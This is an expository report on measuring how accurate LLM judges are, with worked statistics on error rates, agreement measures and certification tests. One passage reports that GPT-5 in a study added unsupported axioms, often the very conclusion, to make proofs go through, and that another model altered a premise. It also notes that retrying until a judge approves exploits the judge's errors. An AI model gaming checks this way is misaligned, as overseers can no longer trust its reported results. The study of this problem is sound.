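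The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a false rejection rate of only 3% but a false acceptance rate of roughly a third. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwQ, a Chinese open model, the false acceptance rate was about 50%. These estimates are approximate because the published figures imply slightly different shares of faithful statements for different judges. Even so, Gemini clearly accepted many more faulty statements than GPT-5, although it was the most accurate of the seven judges, at 85.8% compared with GPT-5's 82.5%.

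Chen and colleagues argue that such judges are reliable enough to compare translation systems, as their paper does. ReForm beat its rivals by margins they consider too large to be due to judging errors. They also had experts check translations by the smaller version of ReForm. The experts found 86.1% correct on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, compared with the LLM judge's figures of 87.7% and 65.6%. This close agreement is good evidence that the judge's totals for this system are about right, but not that its verdicts on particular statements are.

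### Totals that diverge in both directions

In another study, the totals did not match at all. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, re-examined the 488 problems in miniF2F, which come mostly from mathematics competitions. Two specialised translation models, Herald and Kimina, turned the English problems into Lean. The automatic judge worked in two steps: one language model translated the Lean back into English, and another, DeepSeek-V3, compared the result with the original problem. Lean experts also checked the translations. On the 244 problems in the test half of the original benchmark, the judge and the experts arrived at these shares of faithful translations:

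| Translator | Attempts per problem | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Herald | Up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | Up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the judge was too strict. Kimina's result gives a minimum for the false rejection rate. If 88.1% of the translations were faithful and the judge accepted only 58.6%, it must have rejected at least a third of the faithful ones (29.5 of 88.1 percentage points). The true rate is higher if the judge also accepted some unfaithful translations.

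With up to 128 attempts, the judge seemed far too lenient. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. For example, suppose a problem counts as solved once the judge accepts one attempt. If the judge accepts only 2% of unfaithful translations and its errors are independent, a problem with 128 unfaithful attempts has a 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%, chance of being counted as solved. Real errors are not independent, so the true chance would be smaller, but a system that keeps trying until a judge approves will tend to find the judge's mistakes.

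Part of the gap may have arisen because the experts in the 128-attempt test checked only the first translation that compiled for each problem, which may not have been the one the judge accepted. These totals are therefore not enough to calculate the judge's false acceptance rate. The experts' figures could also be too low if a later attempt was faithful. Even so, Herald's reported accuracy of about 97% on this benchmark came from a language model's verdicts, so it is not a reliable measure of the share of problems that Herald translates faithfully.

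### Why validation on weaker systems can mislead

A judge's record can also go out of date when the system it judges improves. Zhang and colleagues had two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, translate the same 227 textbook statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own one-attempt translations, most of which did not compile.

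GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled. A review by AI models attributed only 4 of these rejections to translation errors, 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements and 7 to a mixture of judge mistakes and textbook defects. Earlier, when GPT-5.2 judged an AI agent built on GPT-5.2, human reviewers confirmed 53 of the judge's 64 rejections, or 83%.

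One of these textbook statements, about functions from one space to another, contains a slip. It requires the first space to be Hausdorff, a technical condition, when it should require this of the second. Both newer models copied the slip in essentially the same Lean code. GPT-5.2 gave one translation 10 out of 10, but gave the other 4 and objected to the slip. In other cases it rejected an unusual but equivalent way of writing a definition.

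A judge's rejections can become less trustworthy in this way even if the judge itself does not get worse. Let *e* be the share of translations that are unfaithful, *m* the judge's false acceptance rate and *f* its false rejection rate. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

> *e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

The top of the fraction is the unfaithful translations that the judge rejects, and the bottom is everything it rejects. If *m* and *f* are both 10%, the result for 1,000 translations depends greatly on who wrote them:

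| | Weaker writer | Stronger writer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful translations | 300 | 10 |
| Unfaithful translations rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Faithful translations rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |

The judge accepted 892 of the stronger writer's translations, and only 1 of them is unfaithful. Most of the ones it rejected are faithful too. An expert reviewing the rejections would spend nearly all their time on false alarms and might stop taking rejections seriously. An AI agent that revised every rejected translation would mostly be changing faithful ones, and could damage them.

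The two error rates may also change when a different system writes the translations. GPT-5.2's false rejection rate was an estimated 8% for the older agent. For the newer models it was at least 11% or 12%, if every rejection that was not a translation error counts against the judge. The false acceptance rate could change more, because the weaker systems often made obvious mistakes. Some of their translations used the word "True" as a placeholder for the statement, and others had assumptions that contradicted each other. A judge that catches these mistakes can still miss subtle ones. Nobody reviewed the newer models' accepted translations, so we do not know how many errors GPT-5.2 missed in them.

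The figure of 4 in 54 also depends on the accuracy of the AI reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run checks in Lean, classified each rejection, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the classification. The team tested this procedure on 69 human-labelled translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. It flagged 47 of the 57 that the human majority considered unfaithful and accepted 8 of the 12 that the majority considered faithful. Lean confirmed that two of the other four contained real errors that the people had missed.

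If the reviewers were equally good at finding the newer models' mistakes, the 54 rejections would contain no more than about five real errors. They may have been worse at it, because stronger models' mistakes may be harder to see and Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own translations. But part of the result does not depend on the reviewers. In 10 cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one newer model's translation and rejected the other's essentially identical one. Lean proved the two translations equivalent in 9 of these cases, so GPT-5.2 had both accepted and rejected the same mathematical claim.

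### Rejected paraphrases and altered premises

A stronger model is not always a better judge of specifications. For *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 1,100 requirements that two experts wrote and paired with formulas in a logic for describing what agents can achieve over time. A typical requirement is that a drone can guarantee that it will eventually return to base, and that a rover can too. The team tested translation models on some of these examples, then compared several LLM judges with human experts on 599 translations.

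Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, agreed with the experts most closely. The strongest proprietary models were the least reliable judges. They rejected too many formulas that expressed the requirement correctly but differed from the reference formula, including some they had written themselves. According to the team, the better a model was at writing formulas, the worse it was at judging them. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the better judges on ConsistencyCheck.

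Some requirements in the dataset are ambiguous, as some of CLEVER's were. "Every agent can prevent a breach" could mean that each agent can prevent at least one breach, possibly a different one for each agent, or that every agent can prevent the same breach. For sentences like this, the dataset includes a formula for each reading.

False acceptances are most worrying when the mistake makes a proof easier. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for such mistakes in models' formalizations of 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English, and the model must decide whether the conclusion follows. The model translates the premises into Lean axioms and tries to prove the conclusion or its negation. If it alters a premise, it may be able to prove something that does not follow from the original text.

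The team found no evidence that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did this systematically when they translated and proved in one go. The models usually reported that they could not find a proof, even when the instructions included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. But this finding depends partly on Claude Opus 4.5, an LLM judge that classified the suspicious cases and could have missed some.

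The team then had the model translate the problem in one stage and prove the conclusion in a second, without changing its translation. GPT-5 still added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, often after its first attempts at a proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases that the team analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself, which made the proof valid but worthless. An ordinary program can catch added axioms by comparing the two stages, so this check doesn't need a judge.

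DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed its axioms in the second stage. Its mistakes were already in the first translation, so there was no earlier version to compare them with. In one problem, which it translated and proved in a single pass, the English text mentioned a design by Max. DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores, and then proved the wrong answer. It mentioned the reinterpretation in its written reasoning, but the LLM judge missed it. A reader who compared that premise with the original would probably notice the error, but the Lean code is consistent and shows no sign of it.

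### Why the results differ

The table lists the judges that researchers compared with tests or experts. A dash means there is no comparable rate.

| Study | What the judge assessed | Judge | Reference labels | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 527 program specifications | GPT-5.3-Codex, on its own work | Test cases | 49 of 191 (26%) | 26 of 336 (8%) |
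| Zhang and colleagues | 59 textbook statements translated by Aristotle | Lean, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro combined | Majority of three reviewers | 2 of 12 (17%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected | Claude Opus 5.5, then GPT-6.1 Sol | Majority of the reviewers | 10 of 57 (18%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 859 statements from two benchmarks | GPT-5 | Experts | About 18% | 17% |
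| Chen and colleagues | The same 859 statements | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experts | About a third | 3% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 244 competition problems, one attempt by Kimina | Translation back into English, then DeepSeek-V3 | Lean experts | – | At least 33% |
| Aruta and colleagues | 599 temporal-logic translations | Several LLMs | Experts | – | Excessive among the strongest proprietary models |

These figures can't be used to rank the judges, because some of the differences come from how strict the criteria were. When Zhang and colleagues varied the pass mark for their agent's translations from 7 to 10, the share of all statements whose translations compiled but did not pass ranged from 24.7% to 37.9%. They also ran another LLM-based method, LeanScorer, on Aristotle's 59 translations. It accepted 3 of the 12 unfaithful ones, close to the combined judge's 2, but rejected 11 of the 47 faithful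 ones, while the combined judge rejected 3. LeanScorer used both an older model and different rules, so the comparison does not show which made it stricter.

Experts also have to decide what counts as an error. The annotators for ConsistencyCheck marked a formal statement incorrect if it included the answer to a problem whose English version left the answer open. A judge that considered this harmless would have a higher false acceptance rate even if it understood the mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two reviewers rejected a translation because it did not explicitly state a property that Lean already guaranteed, while the third reviewer and both judges accepted it.

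Judges' accuracy also depends on how difficult the material is. Many of the faults in ConsistencyCheck are in statements that people wrote carefully for published benchmarks, so these faults are likely to be harder to spot than a placeholder from a weak translation model. The subject matters too. GPT-5.2 and Gemini disagreed on 11.7% of the translations in real analysis, the theory behind calculus, and on 5.4% of those in topology.

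In small studies, a single wrong label can noticeably change the result. A later check in Lean showed that one of the Aristotle translations accepted by both the judges and the human majority was unfaithful. Correcting that label would raise the combined judge's false acceptances from 2 of 12 (17%) to 3 of 13 (23%). Agarwal and colleagues had many more specifications, so one wrong label would matter much less, but their tests could miss the same type of fault many times.

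GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications that it had also written, so if it misunderstood a problem when writing the specification, it might misunderstand it in the same way when judging. However, it often seems to have understood the problems well enough. The team looked at problems for which it had written a faulty specification and each input had only one correct output. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems with results. Many of its mistakes therefore probably arose in putting the requirement into formal language.

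Other studies do not settle whether models are too lenient with their own work. In Aruta and colleagues' study, the proprietary models judged their own work too strictly. ReForm and the model that judged it both belong to the Qwen3 family, yet the judge's totals were close to the experts'. Measuring how much self-judging contributed to the 26% false acceptance rate would require giving the same 527 specifications to judges from other model families.

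## Comparing a judge with human experts

An organisation that wants to validate a judge for its own work usually has to collect reference labels from its own experts. The way it collects them can change the measured result as much as the choice of judge does.

### Collecting the reference labels

The organisation has to decide whose judgment the automatic judge should match. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) had rated on four qualities, such as coherence. One judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did.

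Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their scores depended on which news article was summarised and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, while the experts did distinguish between systems. A group of raters can therefore agree with each other without measuring what the organisation cares about.

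For the pre-surgery clinic, the obvious experts are the nurses and anaesthetists who would otherwise check the risk assessments. For a formal specification, they are people who understand both the requirement and the formal language. Many studies use few experts or none. Of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, 13 used no human experts, and the median number was three.

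Experts should label each item without seeing the judge's verdict or one another's labels. In Narayanan's data, the experts rated the summaries twice and could see their colleagues' first scores before the second round. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. They may have corrected real mistakes or deferred to one another, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

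In *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, six people labelled 100 records of the agents' work, with three people on each record. They first labelled the records blind, then reviewed them alongside written rationales. Only the blind labels counted as the main validation, because the rationales could have influenced the later ones.

The organisation also needs a fixed procedure for disagreements between experts. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), two people labelled each comment about an uprising in Bangladesh. If they disagreed, a senior reviewer looked at the comment, and difficult cases went to a small panel. The team kept the two original labels as well as the final one. Agreement between the experts has to be measured from the original labels, because they appear to agree perfectly once every dispute has been settled.

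A random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a judge to help decide whether citations were real. The system was right 96% of the time on its first validation sample, but that result did not rule out the possibility that the judge called every citation real. The researchers then drew a second sample of 150 citations with extra fabricated ones. When the judge overruled a stricter program and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. When it called a citation fabricated, it was right in only 48 of 60. Its main error was calling real citations fabricated, although the researchers had worried that it would call fabricated ones real.

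A sample with extra difficult cases gives the wrong totals unless the organisation weights the results. Suppose a clinic has 900 routine risk assessments and 100 complicated ones, and its experts label 100 of each. The judge is wrong on 2 of the routine ones and 20 of the complicated ones. That is 22 errors in 200, or 11%, but the clinic's real mix is nine tenths routine:

> 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

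*Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws planted in research designs, used this method to check the quality of its items. It showed reviewers a disproportionate number of difficult items, then weighted four difficulty groups by their shares of the full set of 1,858 items.

Items on which the experts disagreed belong in the sample too. Leaving them all out would tend to make the judge look better than it is, and such items will come up in use.

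### Cohen's kappa and the errors it hides

Two raters who both accept most items will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

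The specifications that Agarwal and colleagues tested make a good example, with the test cases as the second rater:

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 | 359 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 | 168 |
| Total | 336 | 191 | 527 |

The judge and the tests agreed on 310 + 142 = 452 specifications, so *A* is 452/527, or 0.858. The judge accepted 68.1% of the specifications and the tests passed 63.8%, so by chance both would approve 0.681 × 0.638 = 43.4% of them. Both would turn down 0.319 × 0.362 = 11.6%. *C* is therefore 0.550, and

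> κ = (0.858 − 0.550) / (1 − 0.550) = 0.68

The correction can be larger. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement.

The judge's false acceptance rate was 26%, even though a kappa of 0.68 is substantial agreement by common rules of thumb. Kappa doesn't reflect this because it treats false acceptances and false rejections alike. If another judge also made 75 errors on these specifications, but with 10 false acceptances and 65 false rejections, its raw agreement would be the same 86% and its kappa would be similar, at 0.71. Its false acceptance rate, however, would be only 5%.

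Kappa also depends on the proportion of faulty items. If only 5% of the specifications were faulty and the judge's two error rates stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to 91% but kappa would fall to 0.42. A minimum kappa is a poor safety requirement because a judge could meet it on one batch and miss it on the next with the same error rates.

Publishing all four counts avoids these problems. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that write programs that find faults in code, did this for its judge, Claude Opus 5. On 400 decisions about whether to accept an agent's work, the judge agreed with the majority of three people 92% of the time. The counts also show that the judge accepted 18 of the 119 items the people had rejected, or 15%.

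*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The task was to find bad pairs in BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs for testing grammar. The LLM judges agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the bad pairs. A single person found 47%, despite agreeing with the majority on only 86.9% of the pairs.

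Bad pairs were so rare that a program approving everything would have agreed with the majority about 95% of the time. The single person agreed less often because most of the pairs that person flagged were fine. That may be too many false alarms for cleaning up a benchmark, but the single person would probably be the better choice for finding dangerous omissions in risk assessments.

### How well the experts agree with one another

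An organisation should report how well its experts agree with one another before reporting anything about the judge. If two experts each accept or reject the same set of items and agree on 70% of them, no judge can average more than 85% agreement with the two, because it can match only one of them on each of the remaining items. An individual expert's rate of agreement with the others is often called the human ceiling. A judge that reaches it disagrees with the experts no more than another expert would, but the judge and the experts could all still be wrong.

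Agreement between human experts can also be so low that matching it means little. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a judge decided whether chatbots had given up a position under pressure. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.41 to 0.47, while the kappa between the human labelers was 0.40. The researchers concluded that the main problem was ambiguity in borderline cases, not a systematic failure of the judge. They may be right, but the human kappa came from only 30 items labeled by more than one person. If the two labels were about equally common, its margin of error would be roughly ±0.3, so the true agreement between people could be well above the judge's agreement with them.

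Researchers often compare the judge with the panel's combined verdict but compare the people with one another, which can also favour the judge. Suppose the judge and each person are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Two people then agree 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the majority of three people about 74% of the time, because the majority makes fewer errors than any one member.

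He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by comparing each person's ratings with the combined ratings of the others. They applied the method to ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. On all three, the best judge from the original study fell below the human level overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

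Selecting items because human raters disagreed on them automatically makes those raters look worse, while the judge's ratings play no part in the selection. This bias affects comparisons in which judges seemed to beat people on the most disputed items. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, that rater showed the same apparent advantage on code summaries as GPT-4-turbo.

### The alternative annotator test

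None of these measures gives a rule for deciding whether a judge may replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one. It needs at least three human annotators, meaning people who label the items, and usually 50 to 100 items. It works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, see whether the judge or the absent annotator is closer to the remaining annotators' labels.
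3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance from the annotator's share, because the judge is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Use a statistical test to see whether the judge's share is reliably higher than the reduced share. If so, the judge wins against this annotator.
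6. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for making several comparisons. The share of annotators the judge beats is its winning rate, and it passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose three nurses label 100 risk assessments, and the test leaves out one of them. On 70 assessments, the judge and this nurse match the other two equally well. The judge does better on 12 and the nurse on 18. The judge's share is 82% and the nurse's is 88%, a gap of 0.06 in the nurse's favour with a standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) of 0.055. With the expert allowance, the test statistic is

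> (0.06 − 0.20) / 0.055 = −2.5

That is low enough for the judge to win, even though the nurse did better more often. With an allowance of 0.1, the statistic is only −0.7 and the judge doesn't win.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some type of prompt. With the plainest prompts, there were two datasets on which no model passed. For images of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none, although their correlations with the human scores were fairly similar, at 0.73 and 0.67. A single result for skin lesions would also have hidden a difference between questions, since all the models passed on colour but had difficulty with shape, such as whether a lesion had an irregular border.

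### When experts have few items in common

The alternative annotator test compares people who have labelled the same items, which makes it hard to run when experts' time is scarce. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) report in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* that both experts and labelled examples are hard to find for old programming languages such as COBOL. They warn that without validation, an organisation's evaluation can become circular, with unverified judges assessing the output of other models.

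*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the alternative annotator test to datasets in which different people label different items. Each item needs at least three human labels. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. The judge passes if the resulting drop in chance-corrected agreement is reliably less than a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.70, the disagreement is 0.30, so the drop must be reliably less than 0.03.

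With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Counting the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge raised the number to 95. An organisation that tries several prompts should choose one using separate items from those used to validate the judge, because the best of five results on the same items is partly luck.

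One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct answers. On that dataset, the test passed 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works on a task where people are right 94% of the time.

Small samples mainly lead the test to reject good judges. In simulations with 100 items, it passed 88% of judges that were better than the human annotators, and with 200 items it passed 98%. Very low human agreement is more dangerous, because even a judge that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, though labels with agreement that low are still far too unreliable for clinical use.

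### Whether matching an average expert is enough

In aviation, a tool must be at least as dependable as the work it replaces. If one nurse of average skill now reads each risk assessment, comparing the judge with an average nurse is reasonable. But the alternative annotator test compares the two across all items together, so its result can hide the judge's mistakes on the rare items where a mistake could kill a patient.

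Suppose 5 of 100 risk assessments contain a dangerous omission, and three nurses label all 100 perfectly. A judge that accepts everything ties with each nurse on 95 items and loses on 5. The gap of 0.05 is far below the expert allowance of 0.2, so the test counts the judge as beating all three nurses, and it passes despite missing every omission. Something similar happened in one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets. People had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral 7B, the only model to pass on consistency, also gave most summaries the top score. The team suggests giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

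The newer test would reject the judge that accepts everything. Replacing one nurse's labels with the judge's would reduce agreement from 1 to about 0.48, and the test permits no loss when the humans all agree. But it still counts a missed drug history and an unnecessary warning as the same kind of disagreement.

The cost allowance is also hard to defend where errors cause severe harm. It is largest for experts, because their time is expensive, so the test is most lenient where people are hardest to replace. Calderon and colleagues say the choice of allowance should also reflect the consequences of mistakes, and that high-stakes fields can use a higher winning rate. A clinic could set the allowance to zero, require the judge to win against every nurse, and run the test separately on assessments with dangerous omissions. It would still need a limit on the false acceptance rate and enough dangerous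 cases to estimate that rate properly.

Both tests compare the judge with one person. A clinic might rely on the majority vote of three people who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. A judge as good as one of them could pass either test, but replacing all three with it would nearly double the error rate, from 10.4% to 20%.

### Whether the human labels are valid

Human labels may themselves be poor evidence, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* about the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no real opinion, and that the wording can change their answers. In the team's analysis of harmfulness ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts.

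The problem is greatest for questions of value, such as whether an answer is appropriate. Whether a patient's record mentions bleomycin is a question of fact. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human ratings can be reliable when the question is clear. But experts can be careless about facts too, and whether an omission is serious is partly a question of value.

An organisation can test its experts' consistency by showing them some items again after a few weeks, or by asking the same question in different words. These checks won't reveal an expert who consistently misunderstands the question. For example, one reviewer might always take "faithful" to mean that a formal specification follows the wording of the requirement, while another takes it to mean that the specification allows the right programs. Written definitions, worked examples and the option to mark an item as ambiguous rather than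 give a verdict all help.

Without trustworthy human labels, nobody knows how accurate the judge is, so doubts about the labels don't strengthen the case for using it. Unreliable labels are also a problem for any test based on agreement with people. Omar and colleagues note that all such tests have trouble with errors that the judge and the people share. In the alternative annotator test, the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer, so a judge loses credit for being right when most of the experts are wrong.

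Formal specifications reduce the reliance on expert opinion, because some of their faults can be demonstrated. If three experts and an automatic judge all approve a specification for sorting, but someone then shows that a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, the specification is wrong despite their approval.

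## Turning a judge's error rates into a decision

A judge's two error rates describe its performance on items that already have reference labels. An organisation usually wants to answer questions about other items, such as how many of a new batch are correct, how many of the accepted ones are wrong, or whether a system fails rarely enough to release.

### Correcting the accepted share

The simplest summary of a judge's work, the share of items it accepts, is a biased estimate of the share that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this and corrects the bias with a formula from medical testing, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, or 1 minus the false rejection rate. Specificity is the share of wrong items that it rejects, or 1 minus the false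 acceptance rate.

From the counts that Agarwal and colleagues published, GPT-5.3-Codex's sensitivity as a judge of its own specifications was 310/336, or 92.3%, and its specificity was 142/191, or 74.3%. The items a judge accepts are a mixture of correct ones and wrong ones that it missed:

> accepted share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If only 20% of a batch were correct, this judge would accept 39%, because it would pass many of the wrong ones. If 95% were correct, it would accept only 89%, because it would reject some of the many good ones. The two kinds of error cancel out only when about 77% are correct. Solving the equation for the true share gives the correction:

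> true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a new batch of which the judge accepts 70%, the estimate is

> (0.7000 + 0.7435 − 1) / (0.9226 + 0.7435 − 1) = 0.4435 / 0.6661 = 66.6%

The denominator measures how well the judge separates correct items from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong items at the same rate. At 0, the formula is undefined, and the accepted share carries no information about how many items are correct.

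### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labelled items. Lee and colleagues combine three sources of chance variation. With *a* for the accepted share of *n* new items, *t* for the corrected share, *q*₁ for the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ correct items and *q*₀ for the specificity measured on *m*₀ wrong ones, the standard error is roughly

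> √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *t*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀] / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

Suppose the new batch has 1,000 specifications. An analyst who ignored the judge's errors would report 70%, plus or minus 2.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. That range excludes the corrected estimate of 66.6%, which has a margin of about 6 points. Judging a million specifications instead of a thousand would only reduce that margin to 4.2 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 527 labelled specifications.

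Lee and colleagues tested their method in simulations with 200 labelled items and a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Their 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost always missed it. They then estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. These intervals were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

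With intervals this wide, the judge may not be worth using. The organisation could instead ignore it and have experts label a random sample of the new batch. With 527 labels from a large batch, the margin would be about 4.0 points, slightly narrower than the 4.2 points from the same number of labels plus unlimited judging by GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are correct. If 95% of the items are correct, it needs about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena reached the required level, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini reached it.

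The judge's advantage is that the organisation can reuse the old labels for later batches. This works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, though the proportion of correct items may change. If the new batch contained subtler mistakes and the false acceptance rate rose from 26% to 40%, an accepted share of 70% would mean that only 57% of the batch was correct. The interval would not reflect this rise, because it accounts for chance but not for changes in the judge's behaviour.

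*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's error rates can make a comparison between models less accurate. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points.

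The judge was much worse at separating right from wrong answers for Gemma than for Qwen. The denominator in the formula was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Measuring the rates separately for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for every system compared, with its margin of error, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems.

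If the cause of such a difference is known, the organisation can sometimes allow for it. For example, a judge may make more mistakes on long answers than on short ones. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring its error rates separately for each length group, correcting each group's result and then combining them. This requires enough labelled items in every group.

### How the mix changes the accepted-error rate

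Someone who receives an accepted specification wants to know the chance that it is wrong. This is the accepted-error rate, and it depends on how many wrong specifications reached the judge. With *e* for the share of items that are wrong, it is

> *e*(1 − specificity) / [*e*(1 − specificity) + (1 − *e*) × sensitivity]

The table applies GPT-5.3-Codex's error rates to batches of 1,000 specifications:

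| Wrong before judging | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 876 | 13 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 738 | 51 | 6.5% |
| 50% | 461 | 128 | 22% |
| 80% | 185 | 205 | 53% |

If only 5% of the specifications were wrong to begin with, almost any judge would look good, because accepting every specification would be a mistake only 5% of the time. If 80% were wrong, a specification the judge accepted would still be more likely to be wrong than right.

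Both ends of the table are realistic. On Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed the tests for 77.8% of the problems, while the open models did so for 21.5% to 25.5%. If GPT-5.3-Codex judged these models' specifications with the same error rates, about 7% of the Gemini specifications it accepted would be wrong, compared with 45% to 50% of those from the open models. These figures are somewhat too high because some of the failed specifications did not compile and would never reach a judge. Even so, switching to a cheaper model could let far more errors through even if the judge stayed the same.

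### Certifying that failures are rare enough

For a release decision, the organisation may not need an exact failure rate, only good evidence that it is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a statistical test for this purpose. It assumes that the system is unacceptable unless the evidence shows otherwise, and works like this:

1. Choose the highest acceptable failure rate, *L*, and the highest acceptable risk of certifying a system that exceeds it, usually 5%.
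2. Have experts label a small random sample of the system's outputs, and run the judge on the same outputs. From these, estimate *c*, the share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects, and *f*, its false rejection rate.
3. Run the judge on a much larger sample and record the share it rejects.
4. Calculate the share it would reject if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, which is *Lc* + (1 − *L*)*f*.
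5. Subtract a safety margin for chance variation in the large sample and in the estimates of *c* and *f*.
6. Certify the system only if the judge rejected less than the resulting threshold.

For a 5% risk, the margin in step 5 is

> 1.645 × √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *L*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + (1 − *L*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₁]

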